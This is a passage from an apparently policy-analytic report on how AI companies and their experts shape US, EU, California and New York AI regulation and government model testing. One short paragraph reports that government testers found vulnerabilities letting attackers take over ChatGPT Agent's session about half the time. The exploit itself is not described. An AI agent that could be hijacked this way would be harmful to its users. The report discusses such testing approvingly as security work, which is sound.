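Companies have the most bargaining power when NIST wants to test their unreleased models, because it has no legal right to see them. NIST announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 (NIST, 2024). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that earlier agreements had been renegotiated to fit the new administration's directives.

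By then the AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that are still unreleased. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. Kwon and Casper found that regulators usually can't see such versions, so the agreements provide some of the access that regulators lack. Specialists from other agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), can join the tests through a taskforce that NIST set up.

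The tests can help a company quickly. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. The work made the product safer and taught CAISI how such attacks work, but the public learned only what OpenAI and CAISI chose to disclose.

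When the American and British institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, they shared the results with the developers before the models' release, then published reports. Giving companies the findings early is sensible, because publishing a working attack before the company fixes it would mainly help attackers.

NIST's announcement does not mention whether a company can ask for cuts or stop publication. It would be reasonable to let a company correct errors and delay details of an unfixed flaw, but if it could also approve the conclusions, the reports would be little better than the company's own. Publishing the clause that covers these rights would show which ones companies have, without revealing trade secrets. Even without a veto, a company that dislikes a report can refuse the next test, and CAISI's staff know this.

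### CAISI in late 2026

When the Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). In autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered the executive branch to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most people still know it as CAISI.

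NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current duties. The centre is to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, help industry develop voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and defends American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. One small office has to look for dangers in companies' models while also helping those companies abroad. This could produce the kind of sympathy for industry that Kwak describes, even if nobody asks for a favour.

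According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI has about $15 million this year, $10 million from Congress and the rest from a loan. Its British counterpart has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Transformer also reports that Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions, heads CAISI's AI safety work, and that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. No law requires the companies or the rest of the government to act on CAISI's findings.

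In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order directs other agencies, including the NSA, to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to allow publication again where possible, in a letter included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

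ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, went further and described the centre as no longer publishing its research. That is too broad, because NIST's own list includes assessments of two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August 2026, guidance on handling incidents, and the November draft on uplift.

Many of the assessments that CAISI has published since 2025 are of Chinese models, starting with DeepSeek's. One reason is that the government has a political interest in publicising their weaknesses. Another is that anyone can download these models, so CAISI can test them without permission and can't lose access by publishing a harsh report, as it could with an unreleased American model. The public therefore knows more about CAISI's opinion of Chinese models than about its opinion of the models most Americans use.

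OpenAI had publicly asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press, so it would be a mistake to conclude that American companies silenced it. The White House recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, according to two former officials cited in the same report. Critics fear that findings could change to suit the tech industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. A company that wants a finding kept quiet may now have more success appealing to the White House than to CAISI's engineers.

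The secrecy extends beyond CAISI. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not release it. The public therefore can't compare its tests with what the companies wanted.

### Writing the first draft

In 2025 NIST began a pilot project to write what it calls "zero drafts". It collects ideas from anyone who offers them, writes a preliminary text, and gives it to a private standards body as a starting point. The body's members then revise the text under their own rules and decide whether to adopt it. The subjects NIST chose included how to document models and datasets and how to test AI systems. It asked for comments on an outline for each.

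In JTC 21, a company with an internal policy on a subject could submit it as the first draft, and everyone else had to argue for changes. With a zero draft, a public body has that advantage. A charity that can't afford to attend committee meetings for three years can send NIST one letter while the text is still open. But NIST gives up control when it hands the draft over. Companies that dislike a clause can later remove it in a committee where the charity has no seat, so NIST would need to compare the adopted standard with its own draft and publish the differences.

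NIST relies more on industry for standards on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In early 2026 CAISI launched an initiative to support standards for secure agents that can work with one another, and it wants industry to lead in developing those standards. This follows the "private sector-led approach" to standards that the US government has long preferred. The approach works reasonably well for a format that lets one company's agent communicate with another's, since a bad format hurts the companies themselves. It works less well for limits on what an agent may do without asking a person, because much of the harm from bad limits falls on other people.

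Industry experts also contribute through NIST's workshops. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting in May with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. NIST (2026) listed the manager of Amazon Web Services' incident response team among the speakers, and the slides for another session covered a scheme for sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, a body that AI companies fund. In October, NIST and two security agencies, including the NSA, published ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue AI agents (Townsend (2026) lists the agencies in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). NIST would have been foolish not to invite Amazon's engineers, who handle real incidents, but the agencies wrote the practices.

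NIST is also building tests that depend less on the companies. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service that grades models on data exclusive to NIST. Developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen, so a good score means more than a good score on a public test. NIST still has to decide what the questions should measure, and the platform covers only selected areas.

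### Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST once relied on the NSA for a technical standard, and the result damaged NIST's reputation for years. The NSA breaks foreign codes and also protects the US government's own. The law required NIST to consult the NSA, which had far more cryptographers.

Encryption depends on numbers that an attacker can't guess. Computers usually make these numbers with a fixed formula that turns a short secret seed into a long stream of them. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four such formulas. The NSA had promoted one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which was much slower than the others.

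The formula uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding a point Q to itself s times gives another point, written sQ. This is easy to calculate, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from Q and sQ. The standard gave two fixed points, P and Q, with no explanation of where they came from. At each step the generator holds a secret number s. It outputs most of the first coordinate of sQ, then takes the first coordinate of sP as its next secret.

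Suppose someone knows a number d such that P = dQ. The generator drops 16 bits of each coordinate before output, so this person can try all 65,536 possible values of the missing bits and recover sQ, along with a few wrong candidates that the next output will rule out. Multiplying by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the generator's next secret and every number it will produce from then on. Whoever chose the points could have picked d first and calculated P from it, and nobody else could find d or prove that anyone had it.

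Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two researchers at Microsoft, showed this at a cryptography conference in August 2007, taking care not to accuse anyone. About 32 bytes of output were enough to predict the rest. Users could have removed the danger by generating their own points, but products needed the published ones for federal certification.

Some of the people involved already knew of the problem. Two cryptographers at Certicom, which took part in the standards work, had filed a patent application in 2005 describing how such points could hide a key. When John Kelsey of NIST asked in 2004 where Q came from, a colleague on the project answered that the NSA had rejected a more open way of generating it and he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. NIST published the standard anyway, and kept the generator in it after the 2007 demonstration.

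In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The agency had eventually become the standard's sole editor. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from its draft revision of the standard. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

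No outsider has produced the number d for NIST's points, so the case against the NSA rests on the leaked memos, the correspondence and the odd choice of design. The design is certainly dangerous. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers showed that an intruder had replaced the value of Q in Juniper's version of the generator. Whoever chose the new value could probably decrypt customers' traffic.

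NIST's outside advisory committee asked a panel of experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the computer scientist Edward Felten, to review what had gone wrong. The committee's July 2014 report recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more closely with academics and keep a full public record of who contributed to a standard. The report said NIST could keep consulting the NSA but had to be able to judge the agency's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST published a revised process for its cryptographic standards in 2016.

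The comparison between the NSA and AI developers is limited because the NSA is a government agency. It had no product to protect and, if the reports are right, it wanted to read other people's communications. It could also keep its reasons classified. Nobody has shown an AI company doing anything similar to a NIST document, and one that tried would risk being exposed by rivals or former employees. Officials also expect an engineer from OpenAI to favour OpenAI, so they can discount what the engineer says, as the regulator does in Crawford and Sobel's model. NIST had less reason to discount what the NSA said because it treated the agency as a partner with the same aim.

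The lesson of the Dual_EC_DRBG case for NIST's work with AI companies concerns its lack of expertise. NIST staff asked the right question about Q, a constant in the algorithm, but accepted a poor answer from the NSA, partly because they couldn't easily do without the agency's help. CAISI is in a similar position when a developer explains why a test result doesn't matter.

Outsiders found the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the formula and the points. The June 2026 order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the classified assessments of AI models with developers and researchers. If an assessment contains a mistake, engineers at the company being tested may be the most likely to notice it, and they have little reason to complain if it makes their model look safer.

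## Company experts and the text of laws

NIST's guidance binds a company only after a legislature, a government buyer or a judge relies on it. Statutes bind companies directly, so AI companies also have their experts advise the people who write them, usually by letter. A company names a clause, explains its objection and often proposes new wording. Public bodies keep these letters, so anyone who obtains one can compare what the company wanted with what became law.

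Finding a company's idea in a statute doesn't prove that the company put it there, as the dispute over the EU's code of practice showed. But comparing the texts shows what kind of change was made. Some changes correct a factual mistake and leave the duty as strict as before, while others only weaken it. Many correct a mistake and also weaken the duty, and those are the hardest for a legislator to judge.

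### OpenAI's paper on the EU AI Act

In September 2022, two months before it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the paper, which *TIME* magazine obtained through freedom-of-information requests, and the records of OpenAI's meetings. At a meeting in June 2022, three OpenAI employees had worried that the company's systems would count as "high-risk", the class with the heaviest duties. A Commission source complained that "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like". OpenAI did so in the September paper, which it says policymakers had asked for.

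| Subject | Draft that OpenAI objected to | OpenAI's proposal | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems | Exempt if the provider rules out high-risk uses, unless it has reason to expect misuse | Exempt if the provider also checks for misuse and takes reasonable measures against it | A separate set of duties for general-purpose models |
| Realistic generated text, audio and video | High-risk | Rely on the Act's transparency duties | Not high-risk as such, but providers must mark the output |
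| Changes to a system already on sale | New assessment if the change affects compliance | Exempt changes made for safety | New assessment if the change affects compliance and the provider had not planned for it |
| Hiring and education | Covers "advertising vacancies" and "assessing students" | Cover systems that make decisions about people | A broad list, with an exemption for systems that don't materially influence decisions |

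OpenAI's best point was about misuse. Under the draft, a provider that studied how people misused its system would find reasons to expect misuse and lose its exemption, while one that never looked would keep it. Officials could have spotted this without inside knowledge, though a company facing the choice was likely to notice first. OpenAI's replacement removed the incentive not to look but also weakened the duty. A company that knew its customers were using its model to screen job applicants would have stayed exempt as long as its countermeasures were "reasonable".

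Legislators adopted neither version. After ChatGPT's popularity surprised them in 2023, they wrote a separate chapter for general-purpose models (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). Something close to the clause OpenAI disliked may be returning through guidance. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a disclaimer won't help providers if people are realistically going to use the system for a high-risk purpose.

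OpenAI had more success on generated content. An amendment in the European Parliament would have made a system high-risk if its text could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated". OpenAI objected that this overlapped with the Act's transparency article, which anyone could check by reading the draft. It also claimed that, with its safeguards, GPT-3's output "does not mislead people". Officials had no way to check this, and it seems doubtful, since a customer could paste the output anywhere. The amendment was gone from the version Parliament approved in June 2023. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. The change greatly reduced the company's duties, although its paper had also suggested watermarks, and the final Act requires providers to mark their output.

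OpenAI also wanted to be able to fix a system that was already on sale without repeating the legal assessment. A filter against hate speech may need frequent updates, and waiting for a new assessment would leave the old filter in place. This was a real defect in the draft, but the proposed exemption for changes made "for safety" would have depended on how the company described its own motives. A stricter filter might also block people who are complaining about the abuse they receive. (OpenAI anticipated part of this problem by offering to undo changes that turned out to be harmful.)

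Parliament's 2023 text, as reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, exempted changes the provider had foreseen in its "initial risk assessment". The enacted definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, instead refers to the "initial conformity assessment", the procedure by which a provider shows that its system meets the Act's requirements. This solves OpenAI's problem because a company can still patch quickly if it plans for patches in advance, and an official can check the plan without having to take the company's word for its motives.

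The draft's entry on hiring covered systems used for "advertising vacancies". OpenAI pointed out that this could include a customer that used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions. The enacted list, in the European Union's *Annex III*, covers systems that "place targeted job advertisements", filter applications or evaluate candidates, so it no longer covers writing an advertisement. This correction is more careful than OpenAI's proposal to limit the entry to systems that "make" decisions, which might have left out a program that ranks 500 applicants for a recruiter who reads only the top ten.

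But legislators also added a general exemption. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify by performing a "narrow procedural task", such as putting CVs into a common format. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that Parliament's version "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The enacted exemption applies to every area on the list, including policing and asylum, while OpenAI's paper discussed only hiring and education.

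The exemption is a fair correction, since a list of sensitive areas will always include some harmless tools, but it also lets providers decide whether their own products are high-risk. Legislators added limits that OpenAI had not suggested. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning, register the system and show the documents to authorities on request, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Nobody knows yet how well these limits work, because the European Union has postponed the duties that the exemption would lift.

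Perrigo reported that several of OpenAI's proposals had reached the "final text", but that text was Parliament's negotiating position, and the law was enacted a year later. OpenAI did get its main request, that general-purpose systems not be treated as high-risk by default. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing. In return, all three became subject to the duties on general-purpose models that the code of practice now spells out.

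### What Anthropic asked for in California

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, is unusually well documented because a company and one of the bill's sponsors both published itemised lists. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down. The developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of a critical harm, such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage.

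On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill if legislators made all the changes it proposed. On 15 August the bill's backers announced amendments, which Calvin explained for one of the sponsoring groups in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Both houses had passed the final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by 29 August.

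| Anthropic's request | Bill as passed | Effect of the request on the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Don't demand a full test plan before training | Developers record their tests before release, in enough detail for others to repeat them | Mostly corrects an error |
| Before any harm, act only on missing or false protocols and imminent danger | Civil penalties only for violations that cause harm or imminent danger, though the state can still seek court orders | Reduces it |
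| Abolish the new Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with its three main tasks moved to an existing agency | Reduces oversight |
| Count the quality of a company's protocol when deciding whether it took reasonable care | Included | Strengthens the incentive |
| Drop uniform pricing for computing power and models | Dropped | Removes a side issue |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept | Would reduce it |
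| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours kept | Would do both |
| Delete "other grave harms" from the definition of critical harm | Kept | Would do both |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Broad protection kept, with simpler rules for contractors | Would reduce it |

The change to the testing rule is the clearest correction. Under the earlier text, developers had to specify their tests before training began. Anthropic explained that training can last months, and a company can't list every test it will want to run on a model that doesn't exist yet. Calvin accepted the argument. Legislators moved the deadline to the model's release but kept the requirement that others be able to repeat the tests, which Anthropic had also wanted to soften.

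Anthropic wanted a retrained model to count as new only if the retraining cost at least $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever was greater. The bill that passed set the threshold at $10 million and also required a minimum amount of computing. For a model that cost $500 million, Anthropic's threshold would have been $50 million, so a company that spent $20 million retraining it could have fallen under the bill but not under Anthropic's version.

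Anthropic's most ambitious request was to change when the state could act. It argued that nobody yet knows which precautions work and that officials would probably prescribe the wrong ones, so the law should let companies choose their own and hold them liable if a poor choice contributes to a catastrophe. This argument is close to the economists' case for delegation, and liability is supposed to bring the company's interests closer to the public's.

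That works less well for very large harms, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $0.5 billion, so it has reason to spend at most a tenth of what the precautions are worth. Anthropic itself wrote that the private sector lacks adequate incentives to manage these risks.

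In one respect, legislators limited penalties more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic wanted the state to be able to punish a company immediately for lying about its protocol. According to Calvin, the amended bill allowed civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, so the state would have had to rely mainly on a court order to deal with a lie that caused neither.

A less conspicuous difference was that Anthropic wanted the agency to be able only to raise the computing threshold, which would have reduced the number of models covered over time. The bill as passed required the agency to update the threshold every year, in either direction. The power to lower it matters because engineers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, matching a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2024 takes a quarter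 as many two years later. The agency could have lowered the threshold to keep covering models of that ability, but the bill gave it no power to lower the $100 million minimum.

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between Anthropic's own version and the original. The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. It still disliked the new power to set binding rules for auditors and the short reporting deadline. Calvin credited the amendments to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers and didn't single out any company.

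### The sponsors' own interests

In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and lobbying for it. SB 1047's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where Calvin worked. Dan Hendrycks, the director of its sister organisation, was also a co-founder of Gray Swan, a start-up that sells AI safety testing. The bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2026, and critics accused him of promoting a law that would create customers for his company. Hendrycks gave up his equity that summer. He also advised Elon Musk's xAI, and Musk supported the bill.

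The criticism was reasonable. Hendrycks was a campaigner, but he was also a developer-affiliated expert, like the companies' engineers. His stake didn't weaken the case for audits, and he was right to sell it, but legislators needed to know about it. The bill itself created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and barred anyone with a financial interest in a company the board regulated from serving on it. The one member from the AI industry would therefore have had to come from a company too small for the bill to cover, or be a former employee who had sold their shares.

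### When companies disagree

Most of the industry opposed the bill. The day after Anthropic's second letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), arguing that the requirements were premature and duplicated federal work. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle the subject. Meta said that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models that anyone can download. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the August amendments but told the Assembly's speaker that substantial problems remained.

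A legislator hearing from one company can't easily tell an impossible rule from an unwelcome one. This is easier when companies disagree. Anthropic reported that it had applied its own safety policy, which resembles the protocols in SB 1047, to two product launches and found it "a reasonable burden" for companies of that size. Sixteen companies had also promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies. It was then hard for a large developer to argue that writing one was premature. The remaining objection was to enforcement, a policy question on which engineers have no special authority.

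In reply to OpenAI's letter, Wiener said that the company had not criticised a single provision of the bill. This omission is informative, because the letter was an obvious place to object if OpenAI's engineers had thought the testing rules were unworkable.

Companies also disagree because their businesses differ. Anthropic keeps its models on its own servers, so it can shut them down, and it already had a detailed protocol. The bill linked liability partly to whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of its peers, which would have favoured a company that had started early. Anthropic's support for the bill was therefore good evidence that a well-prepared developer could comply, but much weaker evidence that Meta could, since Meta's models run on other people's computers. The bill partly addressed Meta's difficulty by requiring developers to be able to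 shut down only the copies they controlled.

In Krishna and Morgan's model, a second adviser helps the decision-maker when the two advisers are biased in opposite directions. Anthropic and the Chamber of Commerce nearly fit that condition on whether to sign the bill, but not on every clause. Both preferred a smaller role for state officials, so their disagreement gave legislators little information about how strong the regulator should be. Legislators would learn most by asking each company which clause it could not meet and showing the answer to its rivals.

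Employees are another source of disagreement, because people with inside knowledge don't always share their employer's interest in the outcome. In its June 2024 analysis of the bill, the staff of a California State Assembly committee quoted an open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warned that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid oversight. The staff presented the bill as a way to strengthen companies' weak obligations to share what they know about risks.

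### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, citing concern about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024). He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

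Newsom's technical objection was to a feature that companies had mostly welcomed. The bill set the threshold high to spare start-ups and academics, and Anthropic had praised it for "largely exempting smaller players". Lowering the threshold would have extended the bill to hundreds of companies and provoked much more opposition. Newsom's argument has some merit, since computing power is only a rough guide to danger. But the bill told an agency to revise the threshold every year, and a law that covers some dangerous models usually protects people better than no law. It is hard to know how much weight he gave to the argument and how much to the lobbying.

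### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would take advice from academics. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, led a working group that published its final report in June 2025. The group was linked to industry through Li, who ran World Labs, a start-up that builds AI models. She had also publicly opposed SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair for the EU's code of practice, was one of the report's main writers.

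The group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect incident reports and encourage outside assessment. It advised combining computing thresholds with other measures. It didn't endorse a particular bill, but Wiener used the report to expand his modest bill, SB 53, in July 2025.

According to the California Legislature (2025), Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, and comply with new whistleblower protections. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, while trade groups including the Consumer Technology Association lobbied against it. The Assembly passed it 45 to 7, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025,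 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

SB 53 is much closer to Anthropic's July 2024 letter than SB 1047 was. Companies decide what goes into their frameworks, and the state enforces requirements to publish them and be honest. SB 53 drops SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk and its identity checks on cloud customers. Companies have 15 days to report most incidents, as Anthropic had asked, and 24 hours when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

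But SB 53 leaves out what Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, which was that a developer should share liability when a poor protocol contributes to a catastrophe. The law instead sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm could have cost 10% of the price of the computing used in training, or $20 million for a model whose computing cost $200 million. On liability, the legislature was more lenient toward developers than the most cooperative of them had requested.

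Legislators also removed a requirement for outside audits, which the July version would have introduced in 2030, although the working group had seen value in outside assessment. This plainly reduced companies' duties. It is impractical to write a test plan for a model that hasn't been built, but a requirement for audits starting in 2030 posed no such problem for a company in 2025. If auditors were scarce, there were more than four years to train them.

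OpenAI had asked Newsom that August to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or had a testing agreement with CAISI. Companies know best how much of a burden duplicate paperwork is. But an agreement with CAISI is voluntary and its terms are mostly private, so the state would have been accepting a document it mostly could not read as proof of compliance. Legislators allowed a narrower exception, under which the emergency office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule that it has reviewed and designated.

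### The RAISE Act in New York

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores. Bores has a degree in computer science, and an industry-funded campaign group later opposed him when he ran for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the condition that legislators amend it, which they did in 2026. New York has two texts six months apart, and most of the negotiation between them was private.

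| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as agreed with the governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for the largest models | Developers above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
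| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Two of the changes between the New York texts, the lower penalties and the loss of the ban, only reduced companies' duties. Engineers could fairly object to the ban because nobody has a reliable method for deciding when a risk becomes "unreasonable". Legislators could have addressed this by defining the term more closely or leaving it to a regulator, but they deleted the ban instead.

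The new revenue test is easier to apply, because a company's accounts show its revenue, whereas an outsider can only estimate what it spent on computing. The test also spares companies that spend heavily before they sell anything. The text that legislators passed would have covered a laboratory that raised $2 billion and spent half of it on training. The signed text would exempt that laboratory from the main duties until it had a successful product, even though its model would be no safer in the meantime.

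Hochul's version also added an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the signed law and repeated that they would prefer a federal one. Their agreement is less informative than their disagreement over SB 1047, because by then New York's bill required little that California law didn't already.

The exception is the reporting deadline. Anthropic had argued in 2024 that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people dealing with an incident. California conceded the point a year later and allowed fifteen days, but New York chose 72 hours. Once the New York law takes effect, which is due to happen in January 2027, the same companies will have to report the same incidents under both deadlines. If the shorter one interferes with the engineers' work, they should soon have an example to cite.

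## Experts who move between companies and government

The company experts who argued over these statutes kept their jobs and wrote to officials from outside government. Others join the government, permanently or for a few months, and many later return to industry. Officials who work alongside an engineer have less need to guess what a company left out of its letter, but they have to ask what the engineer still owns, who pays the engineer's salary and where the engineer is likely to work next.

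### Who pays, and what the expert keeps

| Arrangement | Who pays | Interests that often remain | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent hire | The government | Unsold shares, hopes of a later job in industry | Full conflict-of-interest law, and limits on later lobbying |
| Secondment | Often the home employer, at least in part | A job to return to | The host's conduct rules and the loan agreement |
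| Special government employee (US) | The government, or nobody | Another job, a firm, investments | Conflict-of-interest law, and 130 days of work a year |
| Fellow | A foundation, or companies through a fellowship body | The sponsor's goodwill, the next job | Ethics rules of the host office |
| Member of a scientific panel | A university or other employer, sometimes with a fee for panel work | Research grants, consulting | Declarations of interest and the panel's own rules |
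| Special adviser or envoy (EU) | The European Commission, or nobody | Board seats, shares | EU Staff Regulations and the rules on special advisers |

In the United States, federal officials commit a crime if they take a substantial part in a matter that affects their own finances, their spouse's, or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. The law also covers part-time advisers. Suppose a researcher leaves an AI company for a government job and still holds $2 million of the company's shares. She can sell them, stay out of every matter that affects their value, or ask for a waiver.

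If she sells, she owes up to $476,000 in federal tax. With the ethics office's approval, a permanent employee can postpone the tax by moving the money into government bonds or broad funds. Special government employees are not eligible by law, so the people who serve for the shortest time have the strongest reason to ask for a waiver.

An engineer on secondment from a company may own no shares in it but still know that her old manager will decide her next promotion. The main US scheme for lending staff to federal agencies covers universities and non-profits but not companies, so a non-profit safety research group has a formal route into government that an AI developer lacks.

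### From the labs to the testing institutes

Government testing institutes have hired several senior people from AI companies. Britain's institute hired Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, as chief technology officer. Its first chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, had put money into Anthropic and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build large models.

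Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher at the American institute, had also founded a non-profit that tested GPT-4 before its release and served on the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors. He left the trust when he joined the government in April 2024. Goldman (2024), in *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment of 'effective altruist' AI researcher*, relayed anonymous claims that some staff had threatened to resign over the appointment. They objected to his links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people consider the risk of an AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems.

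That complaint was about his opinions, which an ethics form doesn't cover. Someone who fears a catastrophe probably wants more testing than the companies do, whereas the usual worry about former company staff is that they will want too little. The bias could still matter, since it may affect which dangers a small institute tests for first. The defence is that he was one of the few people who had already done the institute's work. He had helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, and the non-profit he founded was among the first to test models for dangerous abilities.

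People also move from government to companies. Elizabeth Kelly directed the US AI Safety Institute when it signed its testing agreement with Anthropic in August 2024, and she joined Anthropic the following year. Nobody has shown that the prospect of a job affected the agreement, and her job there was about using AI in fields such as health and education. US law permanently bars former officials from representing a new employer to the government on a specific agreement they handled.

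Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became a part-time adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025 and said he would give his pay to charity. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs warned that people could reasonably see these roles as giving the companies unfair access. It told him not to lobby the government for them until two years after he left office. The committee had no power to punish anyone who ignored its advice, and the government abolished it that October.

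### Fellows in Congress

Congress closed its own technology assessment office in 1995, and many members' offices have nobody who can judge a claim about AI models. Fellowships supply these offices with experts for free, because congressional ethics rules allow an outside organization to pay the fellows, with limits on conflicts of interest.

Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supplied most of the foundation's money. He had also invested in Anthropic, and the foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Critics told Bordelon that the network drew attention from present harms such as discrimination towards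 distant catastrophes and a licensing system that would suit the largest companies.

Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and did not direct its fellows' work. Scientific societies have also placed fellows in Congress since 1973 without much complaint. The charge of capture is weak on this evidence. A fellow's salary didn't come from the companies or depend on her advice, and Congress has not passed a licensing law. The concern about selection is more reasonable. A foundation that funds most of the AI specialists in a legislature can choose people who already agree with it, so it doesn't have to instruct any of them.

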